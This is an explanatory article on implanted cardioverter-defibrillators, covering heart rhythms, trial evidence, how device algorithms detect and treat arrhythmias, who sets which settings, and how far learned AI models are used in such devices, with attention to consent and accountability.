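# Implanted heart devices that act without asking the patient: consent and accountability

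## What is an implanted defibrillator, and in what sense does it act first?

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device that doctors place in the chest of a person at risk of sudden death from a fast heart rhythm. It continuously monitors the heart's electrical activity. When its software classifies a rhythm as dangerous, it delivers either a short burst of rapid pacing pulses or an electric shock, without asking the patient, a relative or a doctor at that moment. Herzmedizin, a German cardiology website, estimates that about 100,000 people a year in the European Union receive treatment with an ICD.

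The physician Michel Mirowski conceived the implanted defibrillator more than fifty years ago, after his mentor died of a sudden arrhythmia (a disordered heart rhythm). Levi Watkins implanted the first one in a person on 4 February 1980, in a 57-year-old woman at Johns Hopkins Hospital (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*). Her device weighed 280 grams, detected one rhythm, responded to it in one way, and had no settings for doctors to adjust. By the early 1990s manufacturers had added pacing treatments, better software for telling rhythms apart, and settings that clinicians could choose for each patient.

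### The heartbeat and how it fails

A normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, a patch of cells high in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. These cells produce an electrical impulse by themselves, about 60 to 100 times a minute at rest. The impulse spreads across both atria, which contract, and then reaches the atrioventricular node, normally the only electrical path to the lower chambers, the ventricles. The node delays the impulse for about a tenth of a second while the ventricles fill. Fast-conducting fibres then carry it through both ventricles almost simultaneously, and they contract, pumping blood to the lungs and the rest of the body.

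In ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast rhythm starts in the ventricles, often because an electrical impulse keeps circling a scar left by a heart attack. The ventricles still contract in an organised way, so some blood still moves, but how much depends on the rate and the condition of the heart. A patient in VT may therefore be awake with palpitations or unconscious. VT can turn into ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which electrical activity in the ventricles becomes chaotic and the muscle quivers without pumping.

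Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) begins above the ventricles and is usually not lethal. But its impulses travel down the normal path, so the ventricles race too. A device that counted only ventricular beats often could not tell SVT from ventricular tachycardia (VT), so ICD software also applies rules that don't depend on rate.

VF leaves very little time before a person loses consciousness. *Between life and death*, a review of the brain under oxygen deprivation, describes an experiment that no ethics committee would now permit, in which an investigator compressed the neck arteries of prisoners and of patients with schizophrenia until no blood reached the brain. Their eyes fixed within 5 to 7 seconds, and their heads dropped about a second later. Recordings from patients in cardiac arrest fit this fairly well. The commentary *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling* reports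 that brain activity falls at about 8 seconds and the trace goes flat at roughly 15 to 18. The timing varies from person to person. In older recordings cited by Komagamine (2018) in *The electroencephalogram in syncope*, arrests of about 7 to 13 seconds slowed the brain's waves but did not always cause a blackout.

Cells begin to suffer damage 60 to 90 seconds after circulation stops, and irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes if nobody starts chest compressions, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review. The heart also becomes harder to restart. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* covers 3,723 people in the Amsterdam area who collapsed with VF in front of a witness. The first shock ended the VF in 93% of those who received it within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75%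 after longer delays. Fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, according to *Ventricular fibrillation dynamics reveal regional asymmetry in resilience to cardiac arrest*. In *Ventricular Fibrillation Is a Sign of Life*, Dib, Martins and Flécher (2023) report a rare exception to the usual course, a man who walked into their hospital fully conscious after many hours in VF.

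An ICD is already in place when VF starts, so nobody has to find the patient, call an ambulance or fetch a defibrillator.

### Parts, forms and near relatives

The generator is a sealed metal case that holds the battery, a small computer and the capacitors that store energy for a shock. It typically lasts 5 to 7 years before a doctor has to replace it (Mitchell, 2025, *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators (ICD)*). Insulated wires called leads carry the heart's electrical signal to the generator and carry pacing pulses and shocks back. The device stores this signal, called an electrogram, around each episode. In the clinic, staff use a separate computer called a programmer to read those records by radio and change the settings. At home, a bedside box or phone app forwards data to the clinic but usually cannot change the treatment.

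ICDs come in three forms, which differ mainly in where the lead runs:

- **Through the veins.** The transvenous ICD is the traditional design. The generator sits under the skin or the chest muscle, and one lead passes through a vein into the right ventricle. Some patients have a second lead in the right atrium, and some a third that paces the left ventricle so that both sides contract together.
- **Under the skin.** The subcutaneous ICD has a lead that runs beneath the skin of the chest and touches neither heart nor veins. On its own it cannot deliver antitachycardia pacing (ATP), the short and usually painless burst of rapid pulses that can end VT without a shock.
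- **Under the breastbone.** Here the lead lies behind the breastbone, still outside the heart and veins but close enough to the heart to deliver ATP. US regulators approved the first such system, Medtronic's Aurora, in 2023.

The lead was moved because leads inside the veins and heart cause problems over the years. Hodson (2026), in *AtaCor Medical Enrolls First Patient in ALARION-EV Pivotal Trial*, lists injured vessels, fractured leads, malfunctions and infections, and describes another design, still experimental, whose lead enters between the ribs beside the breastbone. It is not yet known whether patients live equally long with the older and newer forms. *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* pools two randomised trials and finds a hazard ratio for death of 1.22 for the subcutaneous form. A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in two groups,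 and 1 means no difference. The plausible range was 0.89 to 1.66, so the trials do not show a difference but cannot rule out a sizeable one.

People often confuse the ICD with a pacemaker, which treats a heart that beats too slowly, using pulses so weak that patients seldom feel them. An ordinary pacemaker cannot defibrillate, but most transvenous ICDs can also pace a slow heart. An implanted monitor, or loop recorder, is also a small object under the skin of the chest, but it only records the heart's rhythm.

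### Who receives one, and whether it prolongs life

Doctors divide recipients into two groups. Secondary prevention is for people who have survived VF, or a VT that impaired their circulation, without a temporary cause such as a disturbance of blood salts. Mitchell writes that the ICD is the preferred treatment for them. Primary prevention, as defined in the US guideline that Guideline Central reproduces, is for people who have had neither sustained VT nor a sudden cardiac arrest but are at increased risk of them. Most of these people have a weak heart, usually measured by the left ventricular ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. A healthy heart pumps out roughly 55 to 70%, and European cardiologists generally recommend an ICD at 35% or below if medication has not raised the figure. Some people with inherited heart conditions qualify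 on other grounds.

The two groups can be similar in size. At one Dutch hospital, 53.3% of 482 implants were for primary prevention and 46.7% for secondary prevention (Evertz, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2023, *Comparison and predictors of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy for primary and secondary prevention*). But their situations differ a good deal when it comes to consent, because a survivor of VF knows what the device is for, while a person at risk accepts it in case of an event that may never come. JMM observes in *Can AI tell you who needs an ICD?*, a 2026 commentary by physicians, that most people who get an ICD die without it ever having fired.

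The classic trials compared people with and without an ICD and counted deaths from any cause. Leong and colleagues review them:

| Trial | Participants | Deaths with an ICD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVID, CIDS and CASH, pooled | 1,963 people, nearly all survivors of VF or serious VT | 28% lower than with drugs |
| MADIT-II | 1,232 people with a past heart attack and ejection fraction of 30% or less | 35% lower |
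| SCD-HeFT | 2,521 people with heart failure and ejection fraction of 35% or less | 23% lower than with placebo, at five years |
| DINAMIT | 674 people 6 to 40 days after a heart attack | No significant difference |
| DANISH | 1,116 people with heart failure and a weak heart not due to coronary disease | No significant difference |

For MADIT-II, *Use of Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators for Primary Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death* gives a 31% reduction in the risk of death instead of 35%, and the trial's published hazard ratio of 0.69 supports the lower number. In DANISH, the ICD reduced deaths from arrhythmia by 3 percentage points, but total deaths hardly changed because these patients had good medication and many died of causes a shock cannot treat.

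The case for secondary prevention looks solid, but the case for primary prevention rests on trials from when drugs were less effective. *Mortality reduction with implanted defibrillator for primary prevention of sudden death* (Sepehri Shamloo, Chiba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that case still holds after a heart attack. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Plötzlicher Herztod* (2026), the study compared death rates with and without an ICD in 32,214 patients with weak hearts, across three periods between 1995 and 2020. The survival advantage shrank over time and was no longer detectable in the newest data. Doctors chose who received an ICD, rather than assigning devices at random, so differences between the two groups may bias the comparison. A randomised trial by the same research programme should give stronger evidence. Its results were expected in early 2027, according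 to the European Society of Cardiology's *Trial to prevent sudden death after a heart attack enrols first patient*.

Attempts to extend the ICD to people with stronger hearts have been disappointing so far. The REFINE-ICD trial randomised 597 people with a past heart attack, an ejection fraction of 36 to 50% and abnormal electrical markers, and the American College of Cardiology's *REFINE-ICD* (2025) reports no reduction in deaths. The CMR GUIDE trial compared a device that treats arrhythmias with one that only records them, giving 353 people with scarred hearts and the same range of ejection fraction either an ICD or a loop recorder. The American College of Cardiology's *CMR GUIDE* (2026) reports that, after a median of 6.3 years, 3 people with an ICD and 10 with a recorder had died suddenly. The main outcome, which combined sudden death with arrhythmias serious enough to impair the circulation,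 occurred in 7.8% of the ICD group and 9.2% of the recorder group. An ICD stops arrhythmias after they begin, so a patient it rescues from a serious one still counts towards that outcome, and the similar rates therefore don't prove that the ICD did nothing. However, deaths from all causes were also similar in the two groups, and 13 sudden deaths are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Alert-only, ask-first, act-first

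Implanted heart devices differ in what happens between detecting a problem and treating it, and the loop recorder and the ICD are at opposite ends of that range.

An alert-only device informs the patient or clinician but delivers no treatment itself. HealthDay's *Device-Driven, Nurse-Led Intervention Safe but Neutral for Heart Failure Outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which a monitor under the skin flagged a high risk of worsening heart failure, and nurses then adjusted the patient's diuretics by protocol. An ask-first device gives the patient a chance to approve or refuse before it treats. The nearest cardiac example is the wearable defibrillator, a vest that sounds an alarm before it shocks so that a wearer who is awake can press a button to hold off the shock. This counts as asking only in a weak sense, because the vest shocks if the wearer doesn't respond. An act-first device, such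 as the ICD, treats without seeking approval at the time.

The labels describe functions, and one device can have several. An ICD's home monitor also makes it an alert-only device, and a useful one. *Cost-effectiveness of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators for primary prevention in heart failure*, a Japanese modelling study, assumes a quarter fewer hospital admissions for heart failure and attributes this to the monitoring, separately from the shocks.

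The device acts first only on the day of the arrhythmia, when nobody approves the shock. It applies decisions that people made weeks or years earlier to a rhythm that none of those people has seen. A clinician chose the heart rate at which treatment starts, how long a rhythm must last, and whether the device should try ATP before it shocks. The SCD-HeFT investigators, for instance, used what *Use of Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* calls a "conservatively programmed, shock-only" ICD. They decided before any participant went home that the devices would not attempt ATP, and the 23% reduction in deaths applies to ICDs with those settings. The patient also agreed beforehand to this kind of treatment.

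Joseph Selvanayagam, who led CMR GUIDE, likened the ICD to "a personal paramedic for your heart" in SciTechDaily's *Cardiac Breakthrough Could Offer Lifesaving Treatment to More Patients*. The comparison works for the emergency itself, since a paramedic also treats an unconscious person without waiting for permission. It fails for accountability, which means the duty to explain an outcome and to bear its consequences. A paramedic can give reasons to a family or an inquiry, and can lose a licence. An ICD stores an electrogram from which a clinician can work out why it fired, but the device cannot justify the result or bear the consequences. That duty falls on the people and companies that designed the device, chose its settings and followed up the patient, and they did most of this work well before the shock.

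## How does the device decide to treat?

An ICD detects each heartbeat, measures the interval since the previous one, and counts how many recent intervals were short. If it counts enough of them, it usually checks whether the pattern fits VT or a less dangerous rhythm. If its rules call for treatment, it paces the heart or charges for a shock, and it checks the rhythm again before and after the shock. Engineers wrote these rules, and clinicians set many of the numbers they use.

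*Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), the company's own account, describes the whole sequence for its devices. Other manufacturers follow the same outline but count differently. Zanker and colleagues warn clinicians not to assume that a value means the same thing in different companies' algorithms.

### Sensing and timing each beat

The lead in the right ventricle picks up a signal of a few thousandths of a volt. Circuits in the generator amplify and filter it, and the device counts a beat whenever the signal crosses a threshold. It should count the R wave, the tall, steep wave that appears as the ventricles activate, and ignore the slower T wave that follows as they recover.

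The device raises its sensing threshold after each beat, in proportion to the height of that beat, and then gradually lowers it towards a floor. A high fixed threshold would miss ventricular fibrillation, whose signal can be much smaller than that of a normal rhythm, while a low one would pick up T waves. Boston Scientific's default floor is 0.6 millivolts. The device also ignores the ventricular signal for 135 milliseconds after each sensed beat, so that it does not count one contraction twice. The clinician can change the floor but not the 135-millisecond period.

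Dividing 60,000 by the heart rate gives the interval between beats in milliseconds. At 60 beats a minute the interval is 1,000 ms, at 200 it is 300 ms, and at 240 it is 250 ms.

### Rate zones and counters

The clinician programs one to three zones, each a range of heart rates with its own treatment instructions. With three zones, Boston Scientific's defaults start at 140, 160 and 200 beats a minute. The fastest is called the "VF zone", for ventricular fibrillation, but the name is misleading because zones are defined by rate alone, so a regular ventricular tachycardia (VT) at 220 is also treated as part of that zone. The clinician can also make the slowest zone a monitor zone, in which the device records the rhythm without treating it.

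The device waits for a set number of short intervals before treating, since healthy people have extra beats and many runs of VT end by themselves. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, translate the advice of four heart-rhythm societies into settings for each brand. For Medtronic devices, they recommend that 30 of the last 40 intervals be short enough for the VF zone. This allows up to ten longer intervals, because VF is irregular and the device may miss some of its smaller waves.

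Boston Scientific's devices combine a counter with a timer. The device prepares for an episode after three consecutive fast intervals and declares one when 8 of the last 10 are fast. This starts a timer whose length the clinician has set. While it runs, at least 6 of the last 10 intervals must remain fast, or the timer resets. When the timer ends, the most recent interval must also be in the zone.

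When a device detects a fast rhythm by counting the intervals between heartbeats, detection takes less time at higher heart rates. Thirty intervals take 9 seconds at 200 beats a minute, which is the detection time that *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* gives for this setting, and 7.5 seconds at 240. A device that uses a timer instead waits the same time at any heart rate within the timer's zone.

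Detection can be delayed when a VT hovers around the boundary between two zones, because some of its beats may go to one counter and some to the other. Stiles and colleagues caution that this can effectively double the time to detection in Abbott devices. Boston Scientific's design should limit the problem, because an interval that counts as fast in a higher zone also counts in every lower one.

### Telling VT from SVT

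When the count is complete, the device may apply discriminators, the rules that separate VT from SVT. It does so only up to a certain heart rate, because withholding treatment becomes more dangerous as the heart beats faster. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that devices typically treat rhythms in the VF zone without using discriminators. But Medtronic's manual for the Cobalt XT, a recent single-lead ICD, lists discriminators that also work in the VF zone, down to an interval of 260 ms between beats. That is about 230 beats a minute, the upper limit that Stiles and colleagues recommend for several brands.

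Engineers wrote the discriminators below as explicit rules, unlike the learned detectors that researchers train on recordings.

The **sudden onset** test relies on the fact that VT usually starts abruptly, whereas the heart speeds up over many beats during exercise. The software finds the largest drop from one heartbeat interval to the next before the episode and compares it with a threshold. A drop from 800 to 400 ms is 50%, while a jogger's interval might drop from 800 to 780 ms, or 2.5%. The test can fail because some SVTs start suddenly and some VTs begin during exercise. *Case report* describes a patient whose VT followed an unusual sequence of short and long intervals. The calculated change did not exceed the default threshold of 9%, so the device classified the onset as gradual and withheld treatment, even though the rhythm was perfectly regular by its other test. The doctors were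 reluctant to rely on regularity alone because the patient also had episodes of atrial fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm of the upper chambers.

Atrial fibrillation usually makes the ventricles beat at uneven intervals, while ventricular tachycardia (VT) tends to be regular. The device calculates how much the intervals vary and withholds treatment if the variation exceeds a limit. For Boston Scientific devices, the limit is typically 30 ms with one lead, or 20 ms when an atrial lead provides additional information. Some supraventricular tachycardias are as regular as VT, so this test cannot distinguish them from it.

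**Relation between upper and lower chambers.** A device with a lead in the right atrium can compare the atrial and ventricular rates. If the ventricles are beating faster, the atria are very unlikely to be driving them. Boston Scientific devices with this rule switched on then treat the rhythm, even if other discriminators indicate SVT. Equal rates don't distinguish VT from SVT, because impulses can travel in either direction between the atria and ventricles. A faster atrial rate suggests an atrial rhythm, but a patient in atrial fibrillation can have VT at the same time.

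**Beat shape.** An SVT usually activates the ventricles through their normal fast-conducting fibres, so its beats have much the same shape as the patient's normal ones. VT starts elsewhere and spreads along a different route, which changes the shape of the signal. The device stores a template of a normal beat and calculates how closely each fast beat matches it. Boston Scientific's default threshold for a match is 94%. If the clinician lowers it, the device withholds treatment for more SVTs, but also for more VTs. Zanker and colleagues advise setting the threshold above the scores of any VT the patient has had and below those of any SVT.

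A Boston Scientific ICD with an atrial lead and shape matching normally does not treat a rhythm that matches its template. It treats a rhythm that does not match if the rhythm is regular, or if it is irregular and the atrial rate is too low for atrial fibrillation. If the template is missing, the device counts the rhythm as a mismatch, which makes treatment more likely.

Some devices also limit how long they withhold treatment. Medtronic's High Rate Timeout allows treatment of a fast rhythm that continues beyond a programmed period, and Boston Scientific has a similar timer. These limits protect a patient whose VT the software has mistaken for SVT, but they also make the device treat an SVT that lasts long enough. Stiles and colleagues recommend switching off the timer in Boston Scientific devices.

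Discriminators appear to help, based on evidence from the period when doctors often left them off. In *Ventricular Arrhythmia Discriminator Programming*, Srivatsa, Hoppe and colleagues (2007) followed 103 patients for about a year. Of the 24 patients without discriminators, 5 received inappropriate therapy, meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that was not a dangerous ventricular one, compared with 6 of the 79 patients with at least one discriminator. No ventricular arrhythmia went untreated in the second group. Rules for atrial fibrillation and flutter accounted for most of the benefit, and too few devices had shape matching to judge its effect. The study was small, and doctors chose the settings themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

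### Electrical noise and beats counted twice

All of this depends on the device counting real heartbeats. Chest muscles, outside electrical sources and a broken lead can also produce signals that cross the threshold, and these signals often look like an extremely fast rhythm.

Boston Scientific devices continuously measure background noise and raise the sensing floor above it. The clinician cannot switch this off. If the noise is strong, the floor may rise above the heart's own signal, and the device then follows a separate programmed response for pacing.

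Devices check for damaged leads differently, typically by comparing the signal at the tip of the lead with one recorded across a wider area of the chest. If only the signal at the tip shows rapid activity, it is more likely to come from the lead than from the heart. The Cobalt XT withholds arrhythmia detection when it identifies such noise. A related feature, the Lead Integrity Alert, sounds a tone when a lead problem seems likely and changes the device's settings to prevent unnecessary shocks. It makes these changes under rules that Medtronic wrote, before any clinician has reviewed the alert.

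*Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* (Lemmermöhle, Lackermair and colleagues, 2022) examined 94 patients whose leads had failed. An algorithm or remote monitoring detected the failure in 35 patients, 3 of whom had inappropriate shocks. Of the 59 patients whose failure was found another way, 16 had inappropriate shocks. The affected patients averaged 1 shock in the first group and 11 in the second. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of these alerts, because any patient whose failed lead was discovered through a shock was counted in the second group.

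The other common error is to count one heartbeat twice, once for the R wave and again for the T wave. *T Wave Oversensing* (Francis, 2010) compares this to a hospital monitor that beeps twice per heartbeat and raises a false alarm. The device then counts 220 beats a minute when the heart is beating at 110. T waves can become steeper when blood potassium changes or the heart is short of oxygen, so a device that sensed correctly at implantation may start double counting later.

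*Development of ventricular fibrillation after implantation of a biventricular implantable cardioverter defibrillator* describes a case in which a device counted a T wave as a heartbeat after the patient's rhythm changed. While the device was pacing both ventricles, it ignored signals for 300 ms after each paced beat, so it did not sense the T waves. When the patient's heart rate rose above 130 beats per minute, the heart's own conduction took over and the 300 ms period no longer applied. The device sensed a T wave 227 ms after a beat, equivalent to a rate of 264 beats per minute, and began to register an episode in the ventricular fibrillation (VF) zone.

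Filters can recognise when a device counts each heartbeat twice, because steep waves alternate with slower ones. When the Cobalt XT finds that T waves explain a fast rate, it withholds detection. Strik, Ploux and colleagues (2023) report in *T-Wave Oversensing with Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* that the frequency of this error appears to vary between manufacturers.

### Pacing, charging and shocking

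For VT, the device usually tries ATP first. The pulses come slightly faster than the VT, so they can reach tissue ahead of the circling impulse and leave that tissue temporarily unable to conduct. A common setting is eight pulses at 88% of the VT interval, or one every 220 ms for a VT with 250 ms intervals. The pulses are evenly spaced in a burst and get closer together in a ramp.

Clinicians can also program ATP in the VF zone, because some of the rhythms there are fast VTs that pacing can end. Medtronic devices can pace while they charge, so the attempt need not delay the shock. On its *Cobalt XT* product page, Medtronic attributes a 52% reduction in shocked episodes to this feature combined with the 30-of-40 count. The figure comes from the ADVANCE III trial, but the page is marketing material.

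The battery cannot release enough energy at once for a shock, so it first charges a capacitor over several seconds. Medtronic's Aurora, the ICD with a lead under the breastbone, has a 40-joule capacitor, according to the US FDA's approval summary, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2023).

VT can end by itself or because of pacing while the capacitor is charging, so the Cobalt XT rechecks the rhythm and cancels the shock if the arrhythmia has stopped. Its rules also prevent a single early beat at the end of charging from triggering the shock. On Boston Scientific devices, the clinician chooses between "noncommitted" shocks, which a recheck can cancel, and "committed" shocks, which go ahead even if the arrhythmia has stopped.

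When the device shocks a VT, it times the shock to a sensed beat, because a badly timed shock can itself cause VF. Boston Scientific devices ignore all signals for 500 ms after the shock, then start counting again. If the arrhythmia is still present, the device moves to the next treatment on its list. The Cobalt XT's Progressive Episode Therapies feature makes each treatment in an episode at least as aggressive as the one before. Stiles and colleagues give settings for a Medtronic VT zone that consist of one pacing treatment, which may contain several bursts, and then five shocks.

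### How long it takes at 240 beats a minute

Suppose a ventricular arrhythmia starts suddenly at a steady 240 beats a minute. It is above the usual 230 limit for discriminators, so only the count and the clock determine when the device acts. Under four sets of programming, the shortest possible detection times are:

| Programming | Calculation | Time to detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 of 24 intervals | 18 × 0.25 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
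| 30 of 40 intervals | 30 × 0.25 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Boston Scientific, treatment from 200 beats a minute | 8 × 0.25 seconds, plus a 2.5-second clock | 4.5 seconds |
| Boston Scientific, delayed treatment from 185 beats a minute | 8 × 0.25 seconds, plus a 12-second clock | 14 seconds |

The 18-of-24 setting was once common. According to *Development and validation of warning system of ventricular tachyarrhythmia*, the SCD-HeFT trial used it for every rhythm at or above 187 beats a minute. *Follow-up of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* describes a hospital that used it in all zones of its Medtronic devices. Specialists moved to longer counts after trials found that waiting avoided unnecessary treatment. Stiles and colleagues offer both Boston Scientific options for patients with no history of VT, although the wait for the same rhythm differs by almost ten seconds between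 them. In the option with the longer wait, the 12-second clock applies because the VF zone starts at 250 beats a minute, and the first treatment is pacing.

Charging takes longer with higher energies and older batteries, and each device's manual gives typical times. Suppose charging takes 8 seconds and the recheck takes four more intervals, or 1 second. The first shock then comes after 16.5 seconds (7.5 + 8 + 1) with the 30-of-40 setting and after 13.5 seconds with the 18-of-24 setting. ATP during charging would not change either total, but eight pulses before charging would add about 1.8 seconds, plus the time to check the result. With either setting, a patient in VF would usually be unconscious before the shock.

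If the first shock fails, the device uses a shorter count to detect the dangerous rhythm again. SCD-HeFT required 12 of 16 intervals, which takes 3 seconds at this rate. With the same assumptions for charging and rechecking, plus half a second in which the device ignores signals, a second shock would follow about 12.5 seconds after the first.

These times apply only if every beat is fast enough and the device senses each one. Missed beats or a varying rate would lengthen them.

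### Sensing from outside the heart

A subcutaneous ICD has two electrodes on its lead and uses the generator case as a third. It measures the voltage between pairs of these, which gives three possible views, called vectors. *A cluster of inappropriate shocks in a pediatric S-ICD patient* explains that these signals look much like an ordinary electrocardiogram from the skin, and that heart rate largely determines whether the device treats.

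From this distance the T wave can be large relative to the R wave. The device's threshold declines after each beat, as in a transvenous ICD, so the device can count a T wave as a second beat even when it is smaller than the R wave before it. *Deep learning-based insights on T:R ratio behaviour during prolonged screening* points out that patients need a safety margin because both waves fluctuate. Clinicians therefore screen patients before implantation to find a vector in which the R wave is clearly larger than the T wave.

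Stiles and colleagues recommend two zones for this device. In the shock zone, which starts at 230 beats a minute, the device delivers a shock based on heart rate alone. In the "conditional" zone, which starts at 200, it also applies discriminators.

A lead under the breastbone does not guarantee a good signal either. In the trial behind the Aurora's approval, doctors attempted 316 implants and completed 299. Seven of the 17 failures were due to inadequate R-wave signals. In another patient, the device picked up atrial fibrillation in every lead position the doctors tried, and could have misclassified it as ventricular activity.

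### Pacing that adapts after a failed attempt

Ordinary ATP follows a plan that the clinician chose in advance. If one burst fails, the device delivers the next one in the plan, perhaps with the pulses slightly closer together, regardless of why the first failed.

Medtronic's Intrinsic ATP, which is available on the Cobalt XT, designs its bursts during the episode. It bases the first sequence on the recent heart rate history and each later one on how the heart responded to the one before. It continues until the VT ends or it reaches the number of sequences the clinician has allowed. If the VT persists, the device moves on to the next programmed treatment. Medtronic intends Intrinsic ATP for re-entrant VT, in which an impulse circles through the tissue.

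The clinician therefore authorises a method and a maximum number of attempts but does not choose the individual pulses. Testing the method is harder than testing detection, because a recorded arrhythmia cannot change in response to new pulses. Medtronic's *Cobalt XT ICDs and CRT-Ds* cites a 2020 study that used virtual patients to compare a new pacing algorithm with existing methods.

### A simulator that responds to treatment

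*SimICD* (Lydon, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) presents an open simulator for this purpose. In this "closed-loop" simulator, the virtual device treats the virtual heart, the heart's rhythm changes in response, and the device analyses the new signal.

The heart model covers both ventricles, with a shape based on scans of real patients. Its main equation describes how voltage spreads through muscle as electrical currents flow in and out of the cells. To save computing time, it assumes that the spaces inside and outside the cells conduct in proportion to each other. The virtual ICD follows Boston Scientific's manuals, including the 8-of-10 counter, the clock and the comparison of beat shapes. When the ICD triggers pacing, the program restarts the heart model from a saved state at the right moment and adds the pulses.

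Lydon and colleagues created four virtual patients: a healthy one, one whose unscarred heart could produce short runs of VT, and two with scars that could sustain a circling impulse. They ran two kinds of test.

One tested whether the device would withhold unnecessary treatment. Over 30 seconds, the heart produced runs of 8 to 10 extra beats at 120 to 150 a minute, a usually harmless pattern. Some beats fell in the slowest treatment zone, but the device correctly did nothing because no run lasted long enough to trigger treatment.

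The other test involved sustained VT in the two scarred hearts, each at a slower and a faster rate. With the default settings, one burst ended the slower VT in both hearts, but the faster VT continued in both after a burst and a ramp. Lydon and colleagues then slowed the pacing by spacing the pulses at 88% of the VT interval instead of 81%. This ended the faster VT with eight pulses in one heart and twelve in the other.

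This is good evidence that the simulator works as a loop, but not a strong basis for programming devices in real patients. Lydon and colleagues adjusted the settings on the same episodes they then counted as successes, and they used only two scarred hearts. The model has no atria, so it cannot produce SVT or show whether discriminators would prevent a wrong treatment. The published tests covered only pacing, not shocks.

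### What the clinician sets and what the manufacturer fixes

The division varies by brand, but the devices above follow roughly this pattern:

| Step | Manufacturer fixes | Clinician sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Filters, ignored periods after sensed beats, background-noise algorithm | Sensitivity floor |
| Rate zones | Permitted values and defaults | Number of zones, their rates, and whether each treats or only monitors |
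| Counting | Boston Scientific's 8-of-10 rule | Medtronic's interval count, Boston Scientific's clock |
| Discriminators | How the software calculates and combines them | Which ones are on, some thresholds, any time limit |
| Pacing | The method by which adaptive pacing designs a burst | Type of pacing, number of attempts, spacing in ordinary bursts |
| Shock | The method of rechecking | Energy, and on Boston Scientific devices whether a recheck can cancel it |

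Many of the clinician's settings start as the manufacturer's defaults, and the device can work without anyone changing them. Stiles and colleagues mark every recommended setting that differs from the default. For patients without a history of VT, Medtronic's default already matches the recommended 30 of 40 intervals at 188 beats a minute. For Boston Scientific, every recommended clock setting differs from the default, so the clinic has to enter it.

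## How much of this is artificial intelligence, and can the device predict?

ICDs on sale today appear to pace or shock entirely according to rules that engineers wrote. Clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) software to sort ICD patients' recordings or estimate their risk, but this software does not treat anyone. Researchers have also built machine-learning detectors small enough for an implant, and models that forecast arrhythmias months or seconds ahead. The forecasts are better than chance, but most of their alarms would probably be false.

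Companies and researchers use "AI" loosely, but programs can be distinguished by how their numbers are set. In a hand-written rule, engineers or clinicians choose the numbers, such as the 30 short intervals out of 40 in many Medtronic devices. In a learned model, a computer adjusts the numbers, often thousands of them, until the model's answers fit a set of labelled examples. The distinction isn't sharp, because engineers also test their thresholds on recordings. It still matters after a wrong shock, because a clinician can often trace the shock to a particular rule and change a setting, while a network with thousands of numbers has no single setting to correct.

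| Kind of software | In use at the end of 2026? | Can it trigger pacing or a shock? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written detection rules in the ICD | Yes | Yes |
| Learned detectors for the ICD | Apparently only in research | They could, but no ICD on sale is known to use one |
| Learned filters that sort recordings on remote servers | Yes, for implanted and worn monitors | No |
| Forecasts of risk | Heart-failure alerts are in use, arrhythmia forecasts are still in research | No |

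### What decides the shock

Published descriptions of how an ICD processes heartbeats and triggers a shock contain rules and no learned model. Sau, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning-derived cycle length variability metrics predict spontaneously terminating ventricular tachycardia*, note that once the discriminators have classified a rhythm as ventricular tachycardia (VT), treatment depends only on its rate and the number of intervals. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection*, describe detection in ICDs as simple rules that have not changed for decades. That seems too harsh, since manufacturers have added shape matching and checks for lead noise, but these are also rules.

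Boston Scientific's *Using AI to predict and prevent cardiac emergencies* (2025, updated July 2026) gives two examples from the company's heart products. One warns of worsening heart failure, and the other analyses recordings from monitors worn on the body. Neither decides when an ICD treats. None of these sources identifies an ICD, from any company, in which a learned model decides on therapy. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to advertise AI where they use it, so this is good evidence that no such device is on sale, but confirming it would require the FDA's approval files for every current model.

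The review *Intelligent implants* (2026) defines AI as data-driven methods, mainly machine learning, and lists "shock optimization algorithms" as the AI in subcutaneous ICDs, but the entry names no product or trained model. Software that adapts can be mistaken for software that learned from data. Medtronic's Intrinsic ATP adapts its pacing, but a program can do that by following instructions that engineers wrote in advance.

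### Learned detectors and the TinyML contest

The main reason to use a learned detector is that ICDs can mistake supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) for VT. A network might find differences in the signal that nobody has thought to write into a rule. Running a network on an ICD is difficult because the device has little memory and its battery must last for years.

*Personalized Deep Learning for Ventricular Arrhythmias Detection on Medical IoT Systems* (Jia, Ping and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to detect dangerous heart rhythms with a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along a signal to find patterns. The network needed 26.5 kilobytes of storage and classified two seconds of signal in 71 milliseconds on average. Four results in a row showing a dangerous rhythm would trigger a shock, so detection took eight seconds, about as long as in an ordinary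 ICD. If the implant's result was uncertain, it could use a second monitor worn on the body. Doctors would label new recordings, and a remote server would use them to retrain the network for each patient. In the team's own evaluation, inappropriate shocks fell by 6.6% compared with a traditional algorithm, while detection of VT and ventricular fibrillation (VF) was similar.

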